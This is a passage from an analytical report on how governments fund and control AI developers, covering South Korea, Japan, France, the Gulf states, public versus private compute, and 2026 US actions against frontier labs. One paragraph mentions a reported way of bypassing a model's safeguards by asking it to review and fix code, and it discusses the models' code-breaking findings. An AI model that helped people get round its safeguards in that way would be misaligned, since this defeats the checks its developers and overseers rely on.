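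In its first review, in January 2026, the ministry removed NC AI for a low score. It also removed Naver, even though Naver is one of the country's strongest developers, because part of its model used components from Alibaba's Qwen and so failed the independence test. Qwen is Chinese, so the ministry seems to want independence from foreign suppliers in general, not just American ones.

This gives the ministry more say over how companies build their models than British or Indian officials have. The ministry can set technical conditions, and it expects the teams to make their models openly available. This is level 2 control over the models it funds, although a company can leave the contest and build what it likes. A law in force since January 2026 also requires developers of the largest models to report on their safety measures, which is level 1 control.

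The state also buys chips. A supplementary budget in 2025 provided 1.46 trillion won for about 13,000, and the 2026 budget included about 2.1 trillion won for another 15,000. Cloud companies, including Naver, house and run the first batch, so Naver kept supplying the government with computing after losing its place in the contest.

South Korea's total AI budget for 2026 was about 10 trillion won, roughly three times the year before. President Lee Jae-myung won election in June 2025 promising to make the country one of the world's top three in AI, and much of the increase is for robotics, training and the use of AI in industry. The state has long worked closely with the country's largest companies in other fields. Chatham House, a London research institute, describes a government-led partnership that brought these companies and the technology sector into military production. Such ties may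 give officials more influence over a company like SK Telecom than the contest does, but they would not appear in an AI budget.

### Japan's subsidies for developers

Japan has spread its money more widely. Since 2024 its industry ministry has paid part of selected model developers' computing bills through a programme called GENIAC, and has subsidised companies that build data centres. A state research institute also owns a supercomputer, ABCI 3.0, with 6,128 Nvidia chips.

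The ministry budgeted about 387 billion yen (around $2.5 billion) for the year from April 2026 for domestic AI models, data infrastructure and "physical AI", meaning AI that runs robots and other machines. Japanese newspapers reported in December 2025 that the government planned to support a new company with about 1 trillion yen over five years to build a very large Japanese model. SoftBank and the AI developer Preferred Networks were to supply engineers.

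Japan's interest in robots suggests industrial policy more than a wish to control frontier models. Japanese manufacturers have large amounts of factory data and would rather not hand it to a foreign AI company. The government's legal powers are weak. A 2025 law lets it investigate harmful uses of AI and advise companies but sets no penalties, so Japan is at level 1 at most.

### France and Mistral

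Mistral AI, founded in Paris in 2023, is the leading European developer of general-purpose models. The French state invests in the company and buys from it, but doesn't control it. Bpifrance, the public investment bank, holds a small stake. The largest investor in Mistral's September 2025 funding round was ASML, a Dutch maker of chipmaking machines, which paid €1.3 billion for about 11 percent of the company.

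In January 2026 the French armed forces ministry announced a framework agreement that gives the military and several public research bodies access to Mistral's models. The models are to run on infrastructure that France controls, so Mistral could not easily cut off a military user and no American cloud company would be involved. France planned to spend about €2 billion on military AI between 2024 and 2030, or roughly €300 million a year, but the ministry did not publish the total value of Mistral's share.

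The agreement makes the state an ordinary customer (level 0 on the control scale) with unusually secure access. French officials can also block a foreign takeover of Mistral under the country's investment rules, which cover AI. This power costs the state almost nothing but could affect the company's future more than the military contract does.

Buying from Mistral also suits a ministry that is not trying to build the world's most capable model. Chatham House observes that governments develop military AI as often to make up for shortages of time, money and personnel as to reach the frontier. A good domestic model may be enough to make up for those shortages, and the government has little reason to seize its developer.

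In February 2025 President Macron announced €109 billion of AI investment in France, but most of it was to come from private and foreign investors, so the total overstates French public spending. The largest promise, €30 billion to €50 billion for a data-centre campus, came from the United Arab Emirates. MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment fund, later formed a partnership with Bpifrance, Mistral and Nvidia to build it.

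### State-owned developers in the Gulf

Abu Dhabi, the richest of the emirates, runs its AI programme through three main organisations. The Technology Innovation Institute, a government research centre, develops the Falcon models. G42 builds data centres and AI systems. Its chairman is Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, the country's national security adviser and a brother of its president. Its shareholders include the state fund Mubadala and Microsoft, which invested $1.5 billion in 2024 and took a board seat. In March 2024, G42 and Mubadala created the third organisation, MGX, which Sheikh Tahnoon also chairs.

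Saudi Arabia's equivalent is Humain. The kingdom's sovereign wealth fund owns the company, and Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman chairs it. Humain develops an Arabic model called ALLaM and is building large data centres.

The Technology Innovation Institute and Humain reach level 4 because the state runs the development itself. Neither has a frontier model, though the institute's Falcon 180B was among the best openly available models when it came out in 2023. The institute trained it on up to 4,096 Nvidia chips rented from Amazon. A state can therefore operate a developer without owning the computers, and using government-owned compute as a predictor would have given a false negative here.

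None of this spending could have predicted state control. When the Saudi crown prince launched Humain on 12 May 2025, the sovereign wealth fund became its owner and he became its chairman, so the state could decide what Humain built from its first day. Later payments, however large, could not predict control that the state already had. The lead time is therefore zero, as it was for American synthetic rubber and Anglo-Persian Oil.

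Gulf spending could help to predict when a state-run developer will reach the frontier, but American permission to buy chips may be a better indicator. In November 2025 the US Commerce Department approved the sale of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, or equivalents, to each of G42 and Humain, subject to security and reporting conditions. Both companies can afford more chips than the United States has licensed. In that sense the United States has level 2 control over the hardware of other states' developers.

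The Gulf's investments in American companies have brought no visible control either. MGX has bought minority stakes in three competitors, OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic, which suggests that it wants a share of the industry's profits, along with access to chips and expertise. Humain put $3 billion into xAI, and that stake has since become SpaceX shares. None of these deals is known to give the investor a say over models.

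Abu Dhabi may have more leverage as a host. G42 is building Stargate UAE there, a data centre for OpenAI with a planned capacity of one gigawatt. OpenAI and Oracle are to run it, but the local authorities control the land, the electricity supply and the entry of staff. If OpenAI came to depend on the site, the authorities could pressure the company without owning any of its shares.

The Gulf states appear to be funding AI mainly to earn income from something other than oil. They can hardly be seeking independence from American companies, since both have tied themselves more closely to American suppliers. G42 removed Chinese equipment from its systems before the Microsoft deal, largely to satisfy the US government.

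### Money, compute and control by country

The control scores below exclude reviews of foreign takeovers because most of these governments can conduct them. Dollar amounts use rough 2026 exchange rates.

| State | Latest yearly public sum | Government-owned compute | Highest level on the control scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU | €586 million ($0.7 billion) extra for EuroHPC, proposed for 2026, before national contributions | 30,324 chips in January 2026; 27,104 on the way | 2, over general-purpose models on the EU market |
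| UK | About £500 million ($0.7 billion), an equal split of £2 billion over four years | 5,448 chips in the largest machine | 1, through voluntary testing |
| India | 10 billion rupees ($0.1 billion), 2026–27 | 3,000 chips planned; most others belong to private companies | 0, after briefly claiming 2 in March 2024 |
| South Korea | About 10 trillion won ($7 billion), 2026, for all AI | About 13,000 state-funded chips; 15,000 more budgeted | 2, over models in the national contest |
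| Japan | About 387 billion yen ($2.5 billion), 2026–27, including robotics | 6,128 chips in ABCI 3.0 | 1 |
| France | About €300 million ($0.3 billion), military AI only | 1,456 recent chips at the Jean Zay research centre; a classified military machine | 2, through EU law |
| United Arab Emirates | No published total | Unknown; US licence for up to 35,000 chips for G42 | 4, over the Technology Innovation Institute |
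| Saudi Arabia | No published total | Unknown; US licence for up to 35,000 chips for Humain | 4, over Humain |

The sums cover such different things that they are a poor basis for ranking the countries. South Korea's figure includes training courses and factory robots, France's leaves out all civilian research, and the EU's covers one year's addition to one programme.

The two states with the most control over their developers are the only two that publish no total for AI spending. The nearest official figure is Abu Dhabi's plan to spend 13 billion dirhams (about $3.5 billion) on digital government between 2025 and 2027. That money is mainly for computerising public services, so the figure is a poor substitute for the missing total. Leaving both states out, however, would remove the only level 4 cases in the table.

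## How public money and compute compare with private

South Korea's AI budget for 2026 is about $7 billion. Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft together spend that much on buildings and equipment every three days. A ranking of governments by AI budget doesn't show this gap because it leaves out the companies a state might want to control.

A government's influence over a supplier depends more on its share of the supplier's sales than on the amount it spends. American chipmakers became freer to refuse military work in the 1960s even as federal purchases rose, because those purchases made up a shrinking share of their sales. Relative size also matters when a government builds its own computing capacity, because it can credibly threaten to do without a company only if that capacity could replace what the company sells.

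### Public money and private investment

Capital spending is what a company pays for long-lasting assets such as data centres, chips and power equipment. In *Follow the CAPEX*, Fitzgerald (2026) adds up the forecasts that the four companies gave investors in October 2026 and gets $720 billion to $740 billion for the year. The American public figure to compare with the $730 billion midpoint is the Pentagon's $46 billion request for AI infrastructure, which Congress has not granted.

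whole request in one year: $46 billion ÷ $730 billion ≈ 6.3%

request spread over four years: $11.5 billion ÷ $730 billion ≈ 1.6%

money enacted for the programme in fiscal 2026: $0 ÷ $730 billion = 0%

Adding the Energy Department's $1.2 billion request for AI supercomputers would raise the first figure to 6.5 percent.

The $730 billion includes spending on things other than AI. Only $51.1 billion of Amazon's $78.7 billion in the third quarter went to its cloud business, and all four companies also build outside the United States. But the total leaves out Oracle, SpaceX and the smaller cloud companies. Even if only half of it counted, the Pentagon's whole request would be only 12.6 percent of a year's private spending. The four companies also raised their combined forecast for 2026 by roughly $90 billion between January and October, nearly twice the Pentagon's request, and Fitzgerald thinks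 a trillion dollars is likely in 2027.

The public share could rise without new public money if private investment fell. The four companies' free cash flow (the cash left after capital spending) fell 70 percent in a year to $62.4 billion. Amazon, Google and Meta each spent more than they took in during the third quarter. If lenders stopped covering the gap, a modest federal programme could quickly become important to the industry. Rolls-Royce and the French computer maker CII came under closer state direction in similar circumstances, so the companies' borrowing deserves as much attention as the Pentagon's budget.

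### Government customers' share of revenue

For SpaceX, the owner of xAI, the government's share of revenue is about a fifth. Nearly all of that probably pays for rockets and satellites. The Pentagon's agreement with xAI has a ceiling of $200 million, so even if officials had spent all of it in one year it would have made up about 1 percent of SpaceX's 2025 revenue:

$0.2 billion ÷ $18.7 billion ≈ 1.1%

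OpenAI's revenue from all government customers is harder to establish, but its costs give a sense of scale. In *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), Epoch AI, a research group that estimates how much AI computing power exists and who uses it, puts the company's commitments for computing in 2026 at about $50 billion. At that rate, the full $200 million ceiling of OpenAI's Pentagon agreement would pay for about a day and a half of computing, and the $2 million in the public contract record for about 21 minutes.

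$200 million ÷ $50 billion = 0.4%

OpenAI may well spend more than it earns, in which case the ceiling of its Pentagon agreement is a larger share of its revenue than of its costs. Even if its revenue were half its computing bill, the ceiling would be only 0.8 percent of revenue. Google is even less dependent on its Pentagon agreement, since its 2026 capital budget is about a thousand times that agreement's ceiling.

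The government may have some indirect leverage that these low figures don't capture. SpaceX rents computing capacity to Anthropic and Google, according to Epoch AI. The government might therefore be able to affect Anthropic's computing supply by pressuring SpaceX through launch contracts, even though the Pentagon has stopped buying from Anthropic. There is no sign that officials have tried this, and SpaceX would be hard to threaten because it has a near-monopoly on American launches.

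### The shift to private supercomputers

*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) covers about 500 systems that began running between 2019 and early 2025. To be included, a system had to occupy a single campus, contain chips suited to training AI, and have at least 1 percent of the performance of the leading system at the time. The researchers ran web searches for consecutive twelve-day periods, used a language model to extract names and chip counts from the results, and then checked each candidate by hand.

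In 2019 companies owned less than 40 percent of the total computing performance in the dataset, and governments and universities owned about 60 percent. By March 2025 companies owned about 80 percent, and governments and universities owned about 15 percent. The rest had mixed owners or were private projects that received more than a quarter of their funding from a government.

Public computing grew quickly throughout this period, but private computing grew faster. Epoch AI estimates that the total computing power of public clusters rose 1.8-fold a year, compared with 2.7-fold for private clusters. The leading machine of 2019, Summit at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, cost about $200 million. By March 2025 the leader was xAI's Colossus, with 200,000 chips and an estimated hardware cost of $7 billion. The most expensive government machines, Frontier and El Capitan, cost about $600 million each.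 Pilz and colleagues attribute the shift toward private computing mainly to the commercial value of AI. A government laboratory usually needs a few machines for research, while a large technology company may build dozens because it also serves millions of users.

The dataset covers only 10 to 20 percent of the world's AI supercomputer capacity. It includes about half of Meta's and none of Apple's, and a single large addition could noticeably change the percentages. But governments tend to publish more about their machines than companies do, so the missing systems are probably mostly private and the true shift toward private ownership may be larger. The 15 percent counted as public combines universities and governments from every country, so no single state owns that much.

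Later ownership figures also show private companies holding most AI compute. Epoch AI calculates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. Google alone has roughly a quarter, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*.

### Government-owned compute and OpenAI's

Epoch AI compares different chips by converting them to H100-equivalents, dividing each chip's peak speed by that of Nvidia's H100. By this measure, OpenAI had the use of about 1.74 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, Google DeepMind 1.58 million and Anthropic 1.19 million. The estimates are rough, and OpenAI's true figure could plausibly be from 1.25 million to 2.19 million. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of this capacity from cloud companies.

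In March 2025, El Capitan, which belongs to the Lawrence Livermore nuclear weapons laboratory, had the performance of about 44,000 H100s, or 22 percent of that of Colossus.

El Capitan ÷ OpenAI: 44,000 ÷ 1,743,000 ≈ 2.5%

The ratio is a minimum for the American state as a whole, because it leaves out smaller laboratory machines and anything classified. It would rise with Equinox and Solstice, the systems of 10,000 and 100,000 Blackwell chips announced in Argonne National Laboratory's *Argonne expands nation’s AI infrastructure with powerful new supercomputers and public-private partnerships*. In May 2026 engineers were still installing Equinox, and Solstice was to follow, according to gentic.news. If each Blackwell chip counts as about 2.5 H100s, the result depends on what else the calculation includes:

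| Government machines | H100-equivalents | Share of OpenAI's fleet at the end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| El Capitan | 44,000 | 2.5% |
| With Equinox | 69,000 | 4% |
| With Equinox and Solstice | 319,000 | 18% |

The last row overstates government compute relative to OpenAI's. Private partners may own part of the Argonne machines, and OpenAI's fleet will have grown by the time Solstice is running. If the fleet triples, as OpenAI's computing budget is due to in 2026, the 18 percent falls to about 6 percent.

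Still, a government doesn't need a fleet as large as OpenAI's to train one frontier model. Roughly half of OpenAI's computing in 2025 went to serving customers, which a state project could largely skip. The largest known training run in mid-2025 was for xAI's Grok 3, at about 4 × 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. If El Capitan had worked at 40 percent of its peak speed, the assumption that Pilz and colleagues use for training runs, it could have done the same number of operations in under nine months:

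4 × 10²⁶ ÷ (4.4 × 10¹⁹ per second × 0.4) ≈ 23 million seconds ≈ 263 days

That leaves out the many experiments that precede a final run, and the laboratory would have had to stop using its main computer for weapons work. But it means the American government already had enough hardware, in a narrow sense, to train a model of that size slowly. It lacked a team that could do the training, as with synthetic rubber.

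The hardware gap has widened since then. Epoch AI projected that xAI's next site, Colossus 2, would reach about 1.1 million H100-equivalents by July 2026. El Capitan would have about 4 percent of that capacity, down from 22 percent of the leading site's capacity sixteen months earlier.

### What $46 billion would buy

Companies describe the size of large data centres by their electrical power, so the price per gigawatt (GW) shows how large a site a given sum can buy. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* estimates $44 billion per gigawatt of server power, of which about $30 billion pays for computing hardware. *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost* (2025) reports estimates of $35 billion from the brokerage Bernstein and $50 billion to $60 billion from Nvidia, which may have assumed later, more expensive chips.

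OpenAI's fleet used about 1.9 GW at the end of 2025 and had roughly 920,000 H100-equivalents per gigawatt. This ratio can be used to convert power to chips.

| Public money | Power at $35 billion per GW | At $44 billion | At $60 billion | H100-equivalents at $44 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole request, $46.0 billion | 1.3 GW | 1.05 GW | 0.8 GW | About 960,000 |
| AI Arsenal only, $29.5 billion | 0.8 GW | 0.7 GW | 0.5 GW | About 620,000 |

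The second row is more realistic, because $12.3 billion of the full request is for operations and some of the rest would go to data centres that contractors own. Both rows are probably overestimates, because buildings secure enough for secret intelligence cost more than ordinary ones and the conversion doesn't distinguish power for servers from power for a whole site. However, newer chips do more work per watt, which would raise the figures in the last column.

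The closest private match for the full $46 billion is the site Amazon built for Anthropic at New Carlisle, Indiana. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) puts it at 1,037 megawatts (MW) in November 2026, ahead of Colossus 2 at 946 MW and OpenAI's site at Abilene, Texas, at 824 MW. Such estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80 percent of the time. Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin should reach 2,263 MW in 2028, around when a government programme started in 2027 might begin to deliver. The Pentagon also wants several sites, so none would come close to the largest private one.

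The $46 billion is 6 percent of what four companies invest in a year, far too little to give the state much influence over the industry as a buyer. But it would pay for more than half as much computing power as OpenAI had at the end of 2025. A government that wants its own model has to match only one developer, so ratios to industry spending understate how close it could get to level 4.

### The Manhattan Project at today's scale

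*How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?* (Berg and Ho, 2025) examines a national project that pools private computing under one organisation and has a budget on the scale of the Manhattan Project or the Apollo moon programme. The Manhattan Project cost 0.4 percent of American output in its peak year, equivalent to about $122 billion in mid-2025, and Apollo cost about 0.8 percent in its peak year.

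The economy has grown since they wrote. The Senate Appropriations Committee equates its defence bill for fiscal 2027 with 3.22 percent of output, which implies an economy of about $33.3 trillion:

$1,072.7 billion ÷ 0.0322 ≈ $33.3 trillion

Manhattan Project peak: 0.4% × $33.3 trillion ≈ $133 billion a year

Apollo peak: 0.8% × $33.3 trillion ≈ $266 billion a year

The Pentagon's whole request is about a third of $133 billion, the present-day equivalent of the Manhattan Project's peak year of spending. If the request is spread over four years, the annual amount is less than a tenth of that peak. At $44 billion per gigawatt, $133 billion in annual spending would add about 3 GW a year.

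Private companies have already passed both benchmarks. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* puts investment in computing infrastructure at 1.4 percent of American output in the first quarter of 2026, three and a half times the Manhattan Project's peak share. In the 1940s nobody else was building plants to enrich uranium, so 0.4 percent of output bought the state nearly the whole technology. A state programme of the same relative size today would supply about 15 percent of the combined spending of the government and the four technology companies:

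$133 billion ÷ ($133 billion + $730 billion) ≈ 15%

The government would need to spend about $243 billion a year to supply a quarter, which is the historical coding rule's threshold for a jump. Only a programme on the scale of Apollo would pass that threshold.

Much of the acceleration in Berg and Ho's scenario comes from pooling chips that companies would have bought anyway. By combining three years of Apollo-scale spending with forecasts of Nvidia's sales, they estimate that such a project could finish a training run about 10,000 times the size of GPT-4's by the end of 2027. Pooling existing resources alone would move progress forward by about a year. According to later figures from Epoch AI, the five leading American developers had access to about 6.1 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, three and a half times OpenAI's fleet. Buying that many would cost about $290 billion at the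 prices used above. A government with the legal power to direct those chips could use them for much less.

### Power that doesn't depend on share

The main objection to using ratios at all is that a state that pays for 1 percent of an industry may still control it if companies need something that only the state can grant. Companies building AI data centres need permits, electricity and, for foreign business, export licences. Those that want classified government work need security clearances.

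Electricity is probably the most important of these inside the United States. A gigawatt site uses more power than San Diego does on average. Berg and Ho point out that the government could use the Defense Production Act to put a favoured project's orders for generating equipment first, or to requisition power from nearby plants. They count more than 100 uses of the act during the Covid pandemic. Moving one company to the front of the queue also delays its competitors. Permits work in a similar way. The federal order that Argonne National Laboratory cites in announcing its new machines is meant to speed up data-centre construction, but an agency that can speed up a permit can usually delay one too.

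Export licences have given the United States more control over foreign developers than money could have. Pilz and colleagues argue that Washington could block chips for another government's AI programme if that programme threatened the American lead. A shortage of chips has limited China's data centres. Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has about 7 percent of the computing capacity of Colossus 2, according to Epoch AI. Export rules have less effect on an American company that builds at home and sells mainly to American customers, but few frontier developers do both.

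The government's leverage from security clearances, by contrast, does depend on its share of a company's revenue. A company that loses its clearances loses only its classified contracts. That could put a missile maker out of business, but OpenAI would lose income that is probably small compared with its computing bill. If classified work grew to a tenth of a developer's revenue, the threat would become serious, and the revenue ratio would show the change.

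The objection is right about permits, power and exports, and it limits what the ratios can show. They measure whether a government can buy influence or manage without a company, but not whether it can give orders.

These legal powers, however, are better for stopping a project than for running one. An official who withholds a grid connection can delay a training run (level 2) but can't easily make engineers train a different model. The Defense Production Act goes further and could support level 3, within whatever limits the courts set. Data centres and computing equipment have become a leading source of growth in American private investment, so using these powers also hurts the government, and a threat to halt construction may not be credible.

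A small public share might even encourage officials to seek more legal control. In 2019 the American government could learn a lot about the leading AI supercomputers because its own laboratories ran them. Companies now run the largest ones and often publish little about them. Pilz and colleagues suggest that governments could require companies to report the performance of their biggest systems and the total size of their infrastructure. This would be level 1 control and would cost the state almost nothing.

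## Whether spending came before the controls the United States has imposed

The US government introduced a reporting rule of this kind in October 2023 and dropped it less than fifteen months later. In 2026 officials barred Anthropic from defence work, made it withdraw two models and asked three companies to pause a line of research. Of these actions, only the ban on defence work arose from a government contract, and the Pentagon is known to have committed only about $2 million under that contract.

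| Date | Control | Legal power | Level | Public money beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | Reports on large models and computing clusters | Defense Production Act | 1 | None needed |
| January 2025 | Repeal of those reports | President's power over executive orders | 0 | Federal AI spending was rising |
| March 2026 | Supply-chain-risk label on Anthropic | Two procurement laws | 2, for defence work | About $2 million committed from 2025 |
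| June 2026 | Access for officials before release | None; the order asks for volunteers | 1 | None known |
| 12 June 2026 | Withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Export controls | 2 | Only the Pentagon agreement, by then cancelled |
| 29 September 2026 | White House Accord on Super Intelligence | None; companies signed voluntarily | 0 | None known |
| October to November 2026 | Pause in some cryptography research | None known; officials asked | 2, for one field | None known, apart from the NSA's existing budget |

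All three level 2 entries are false negatives under the historical coding rule, because the Pentagon's agreements with frontier developers were far below the one-quarter threshold for a jump in spending.

### The reporting rule of 2023

After the Biden administration's order, the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department's export-control office, began turning it into regular reporting rules. The Cairo Review considers the order important mainly as a precedent, because it treated large models and computing clusters as national security matters that the state was entitled to know about.

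The repeal is a useful test because a good indicator of control should also fall when control does. Federal agencies committed money to AI contracts about seven times as fast between September 2023 and March 2026 as in the preceding period. Control over developers fell from level 1 to level 0 partway through this surge, because a new president disagreed with the old one.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

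The American military began using Claude, Anthropic's family of models, in 2024, according to a court order quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). Anthropic signed its own agreement with the Pentagon in July 2025. The agreement prohibited using Claude for "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans".

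Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) traces the dispute through the appeals court's opinion. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told his department to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts. On 24 February he met Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and gave him until 27 February to accept the language. Anthropic refused a day before the deadline.

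The government did far more than cancel a contract. On 27 February and 3 March, Trump and Hegseth declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk and ordered every federal agency to stop using its products permanently. They also forbade defence contractors to do any business with the company, including non-military business, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). On 6 March, the Pentagon's chief information officer gave the department 180 days to remove Anthropic's products.

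Hegseth applied the label under two laws, and Anthropic challenged each use in a separate court. In August Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco struck down the label under the narrower law and blocked both the government-wide ban and the order to contractors. She found that the administration had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its views on AI safety, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). In September a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the label under the other law, a 2018 act on the security of federal purchasing.

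The Washington case depended on the meaning of "manipulate". The 2018 act covers the risk that someone might manipulate a product so that it stops working as intended. Anthropic said it had no hidden switch for turning Claude off. The majority answered that Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour each time it trains a new version, and that the military can't keep using old versions for ever. It considered the company's motives irrelevant. Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She argued that the act lists "manipulate" beside words such as "sabotage", which suggests that Congress meant deliberate deception. She warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept the Pentagon's terms or risk the same label.

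The label scores level 2 for defence work, because the Pentagon can now stop contractors from using Claude there, which an ordinary customer could not do. It scores 0 for Claude's other customers. Hegseth wanted something closer to level 3, a say over the uses that Anthropic allows, but Anthropic kept its terms and lost the work.

The contracts at first gave Anthropic a say in military policy. According to media reports that Anthropic submitted to the court, the company had raised concerns with Palantir, a defence software contractor, about the role of Anthropic's technology in the January operation to capture Venezuela's president. The Pentagon cited an executive's questions about a sensitive operation as a reason to doubt that Claude would stay available, although Anthropic suggested that this was a misunderstanding. The same contracts then gave the government leverage over the company,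 because the 2018 act deals with risks in what the government and its contractors buy. The act would have been little use against a company that sold nothing to either.

This supports the idea that contracts lead to control, but the size of the contract would have been no help to a forecaster. OpenAI, Google and xAI had agreements with the same $200 million ceiling and received no label. Six companies later signed the White House Accord: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. They make a small comparison group:

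P(2025 agreement | label) = 1 ÷ 1 = 1.0

P(2025 agreement | no label) = 3 ÷ 5 = 0.6

likelihood ratio = 1.0 ÷ 0.6 ≈ 1.7

There is only one label, so the ratio could easily be a coincidence. A contract's terms would probably have been a better predictor, since the dispute was about two prohibited uses.

The dispute also shows that the government can have more leverage over a company than its share of the company's revenue suggests. Anthropic says the label has cost it billions of dollars in business, at least ten times the ceiling of its Pentagon agreement, so most of that loss must have come from other customers.

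The two courts disagree about the cause, which affects how far the case supports the indicator. The Washington majority held that the Pentagon excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term. If so, the purchase of AI services led to the control. Judge Lin's finding of retaliation suggests that the company's public criticism also mattered, and a budget doesn't record that. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). Morse, in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026), thinks the court will probably rehear it, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. If Anthropic won, the score for defence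 work would fall back to 0.

### Voluntary access and the withdrawal of Fable 5

Trump's June 2026 order invites developers to let officials test models before release, using classified benchmarks and with protection for trade secrets, and rejects a licensing system. The White House had pulled back a slightly different version in late May, a decision The Cairo Review attributes to disagreement within the administration. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a Commerce Department body that evaluates models, already had voluntary arrangements with OpenAI and Anthropic. The department announced on a web page that xAI, Google and Microsoft had joined them, but soon took the page down.

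The same month, officials used a much stronger power. On 12 June, Anthropic received an export-control directive to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, including those living in the United States and its own foreign employees. The company disabled both models for everyone that day. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) described Fable 5 as a model that hundreds of millions of people could use.

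The letter gave no details of the threat. Anthropic believed the reason was the reported method of bypassing Fable 5's safeguards, which was essentially to ask the model to read a particular body of code and fix its flaws. Anthropic said the demonstration had found only a few minor, already known flaws, which other public models could also find. Anthropic has an obvious interest in minimising the problem, and officials did not publish their evidence. According to The Cairo Review, press reports suggest that the warning came from Amazon's cloud business.

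Spending is a poor explanation for any of these actions. The Pentagon had cancelled its agreement with Anthropic more than three months earlier, so officials could not have threatened to cancel it. They also did not act because they lacked earlier access, since Anthropic had worked with the government for weeks before the launch to test the safeguards. Officials already had level 1 control and moved to level 2 when they received new information.

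Officials banned foreign users, but Anthropic concluded that it could comply with the order only by shutting out Americans as well. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's client guide, *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, calls the directive an escalation and advises companies to consider whether they need ways to check users' nationality. A developer that could check nationality might keep serving Americans under a similar order. The restriction on Fable 5 was temporary, but Anthropic's immediate compliance showed that the government could have a leading model withdrawn within hours.

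### The White House Accord

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump and the six companies signed on 29 September, asks much less of developers. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists its four layers:

- internal controls that monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended;
- an internal team that checks those controls;
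- an outside auditor or evaluator;
- an independent committee of the company's board, which receives the reports.

The Accord scores 0 because the auditors report to the board and it creates no new regulatory requirements, even though it deals directly with how companies build and release frontier models. It would reach level 1 if the auditors' findings also went to officials.

Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, interprets the Accord as the government choosing industry self-regulation in response to a series of safety failures. Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the companies' "self-policing". His adviser David Sacks treated the matter as settled, while Amodei told reporters it was only a start. The Accord leaves room for later laws.

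Since then, officials have taken a larger part in carrying it out. A White House task force adopted its charter in October, according to *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026). On 3 December, its members and the six companies agreed on deadlines, according to a White House statement cited in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. By 31 December, each company is to form its internal team, hire an auditor and announce a process for its controls. Minimum internal standards are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies "will aim" to have their board committees meet by then. A company that missed these dates would break a promise to the president but face no set penalty.

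The Accord is good evidence that the administration did not want general rules for the industry, but weaker evidence that it did not want control. That same year, officials withdrew Fable 5 without a general rule, and they may have privately done the same to other models. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, reports that the administration has "rejected or pulled back several models" and likens the NSA's scrutiny of unreleased systems to a secret regulatory regime. VandeHei does not name the models or give dates, so they may include Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

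If the account is right, level 2 control over releases was wider than the public timeline shows, and some of it may have begun earlier. Secrecy about controls would then bias the evidence in favour of spending as a predictor, because a forecaster who dated control from its first appearance in the press would place it too late and make earlier spending look like a better warning than it was.

### The pause in cryptography research

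Cryptography protects bank transfers, messages and state secrets with mathematical problems that are too hard for an attacker to solve. In 2026, researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic who were testing unreleased models separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography used on the internet and reported them to the government. According to VandeHei, the companies have not broken encryption but believe they plausibly could with enough computing power, and intelligence officials fear that China might steal the work.

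The NSA asked the companies to pause their work. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all did so, according to two unnamed sources in The Jerusalem Post's *NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work*, a Reuters report of 7 December. One source said Anthropic's work had been on hold since October and Google's had nearly stopped in November. VandeHei found it unclear whether every company had agreed.

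OpenAI and Anthropic replied to the press reports in a joint statement on 5 December (Anthropic, 2026). They neither confirmed nor denied a pause, but said they had restricted access to the findings, would not publish their methods, and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping to develop new attacks. They also defended testing a model's code-breaking ability before release, and cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's view that slowing legitimate research will not stop adversaries from making the same discoveries. The companies may therefore have complied with a policy they thought unwise.

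A requested pause still counts on the control scale if the company complies. It fits level 2 best, because officials stopped some research but did not tell the companies what to do instead. It is also more intrusive than the Fable 5 directive was, since it applies to work that may never become a product.

The NSA was considering stricter rules in early December. It had shown the companies proposals to require security clearances for sensitive cryptography work, let the agency see important findings first, and limit what commercial users can do. Reuters could not establish whether the proposals would be legal requirements or who would enforce them. The rules would be the tightest American restrictions on cryptography since the export licences of the 1990s. There is less resistance this time from at least one company, since OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said publicly that the government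 was right to make such decisions.

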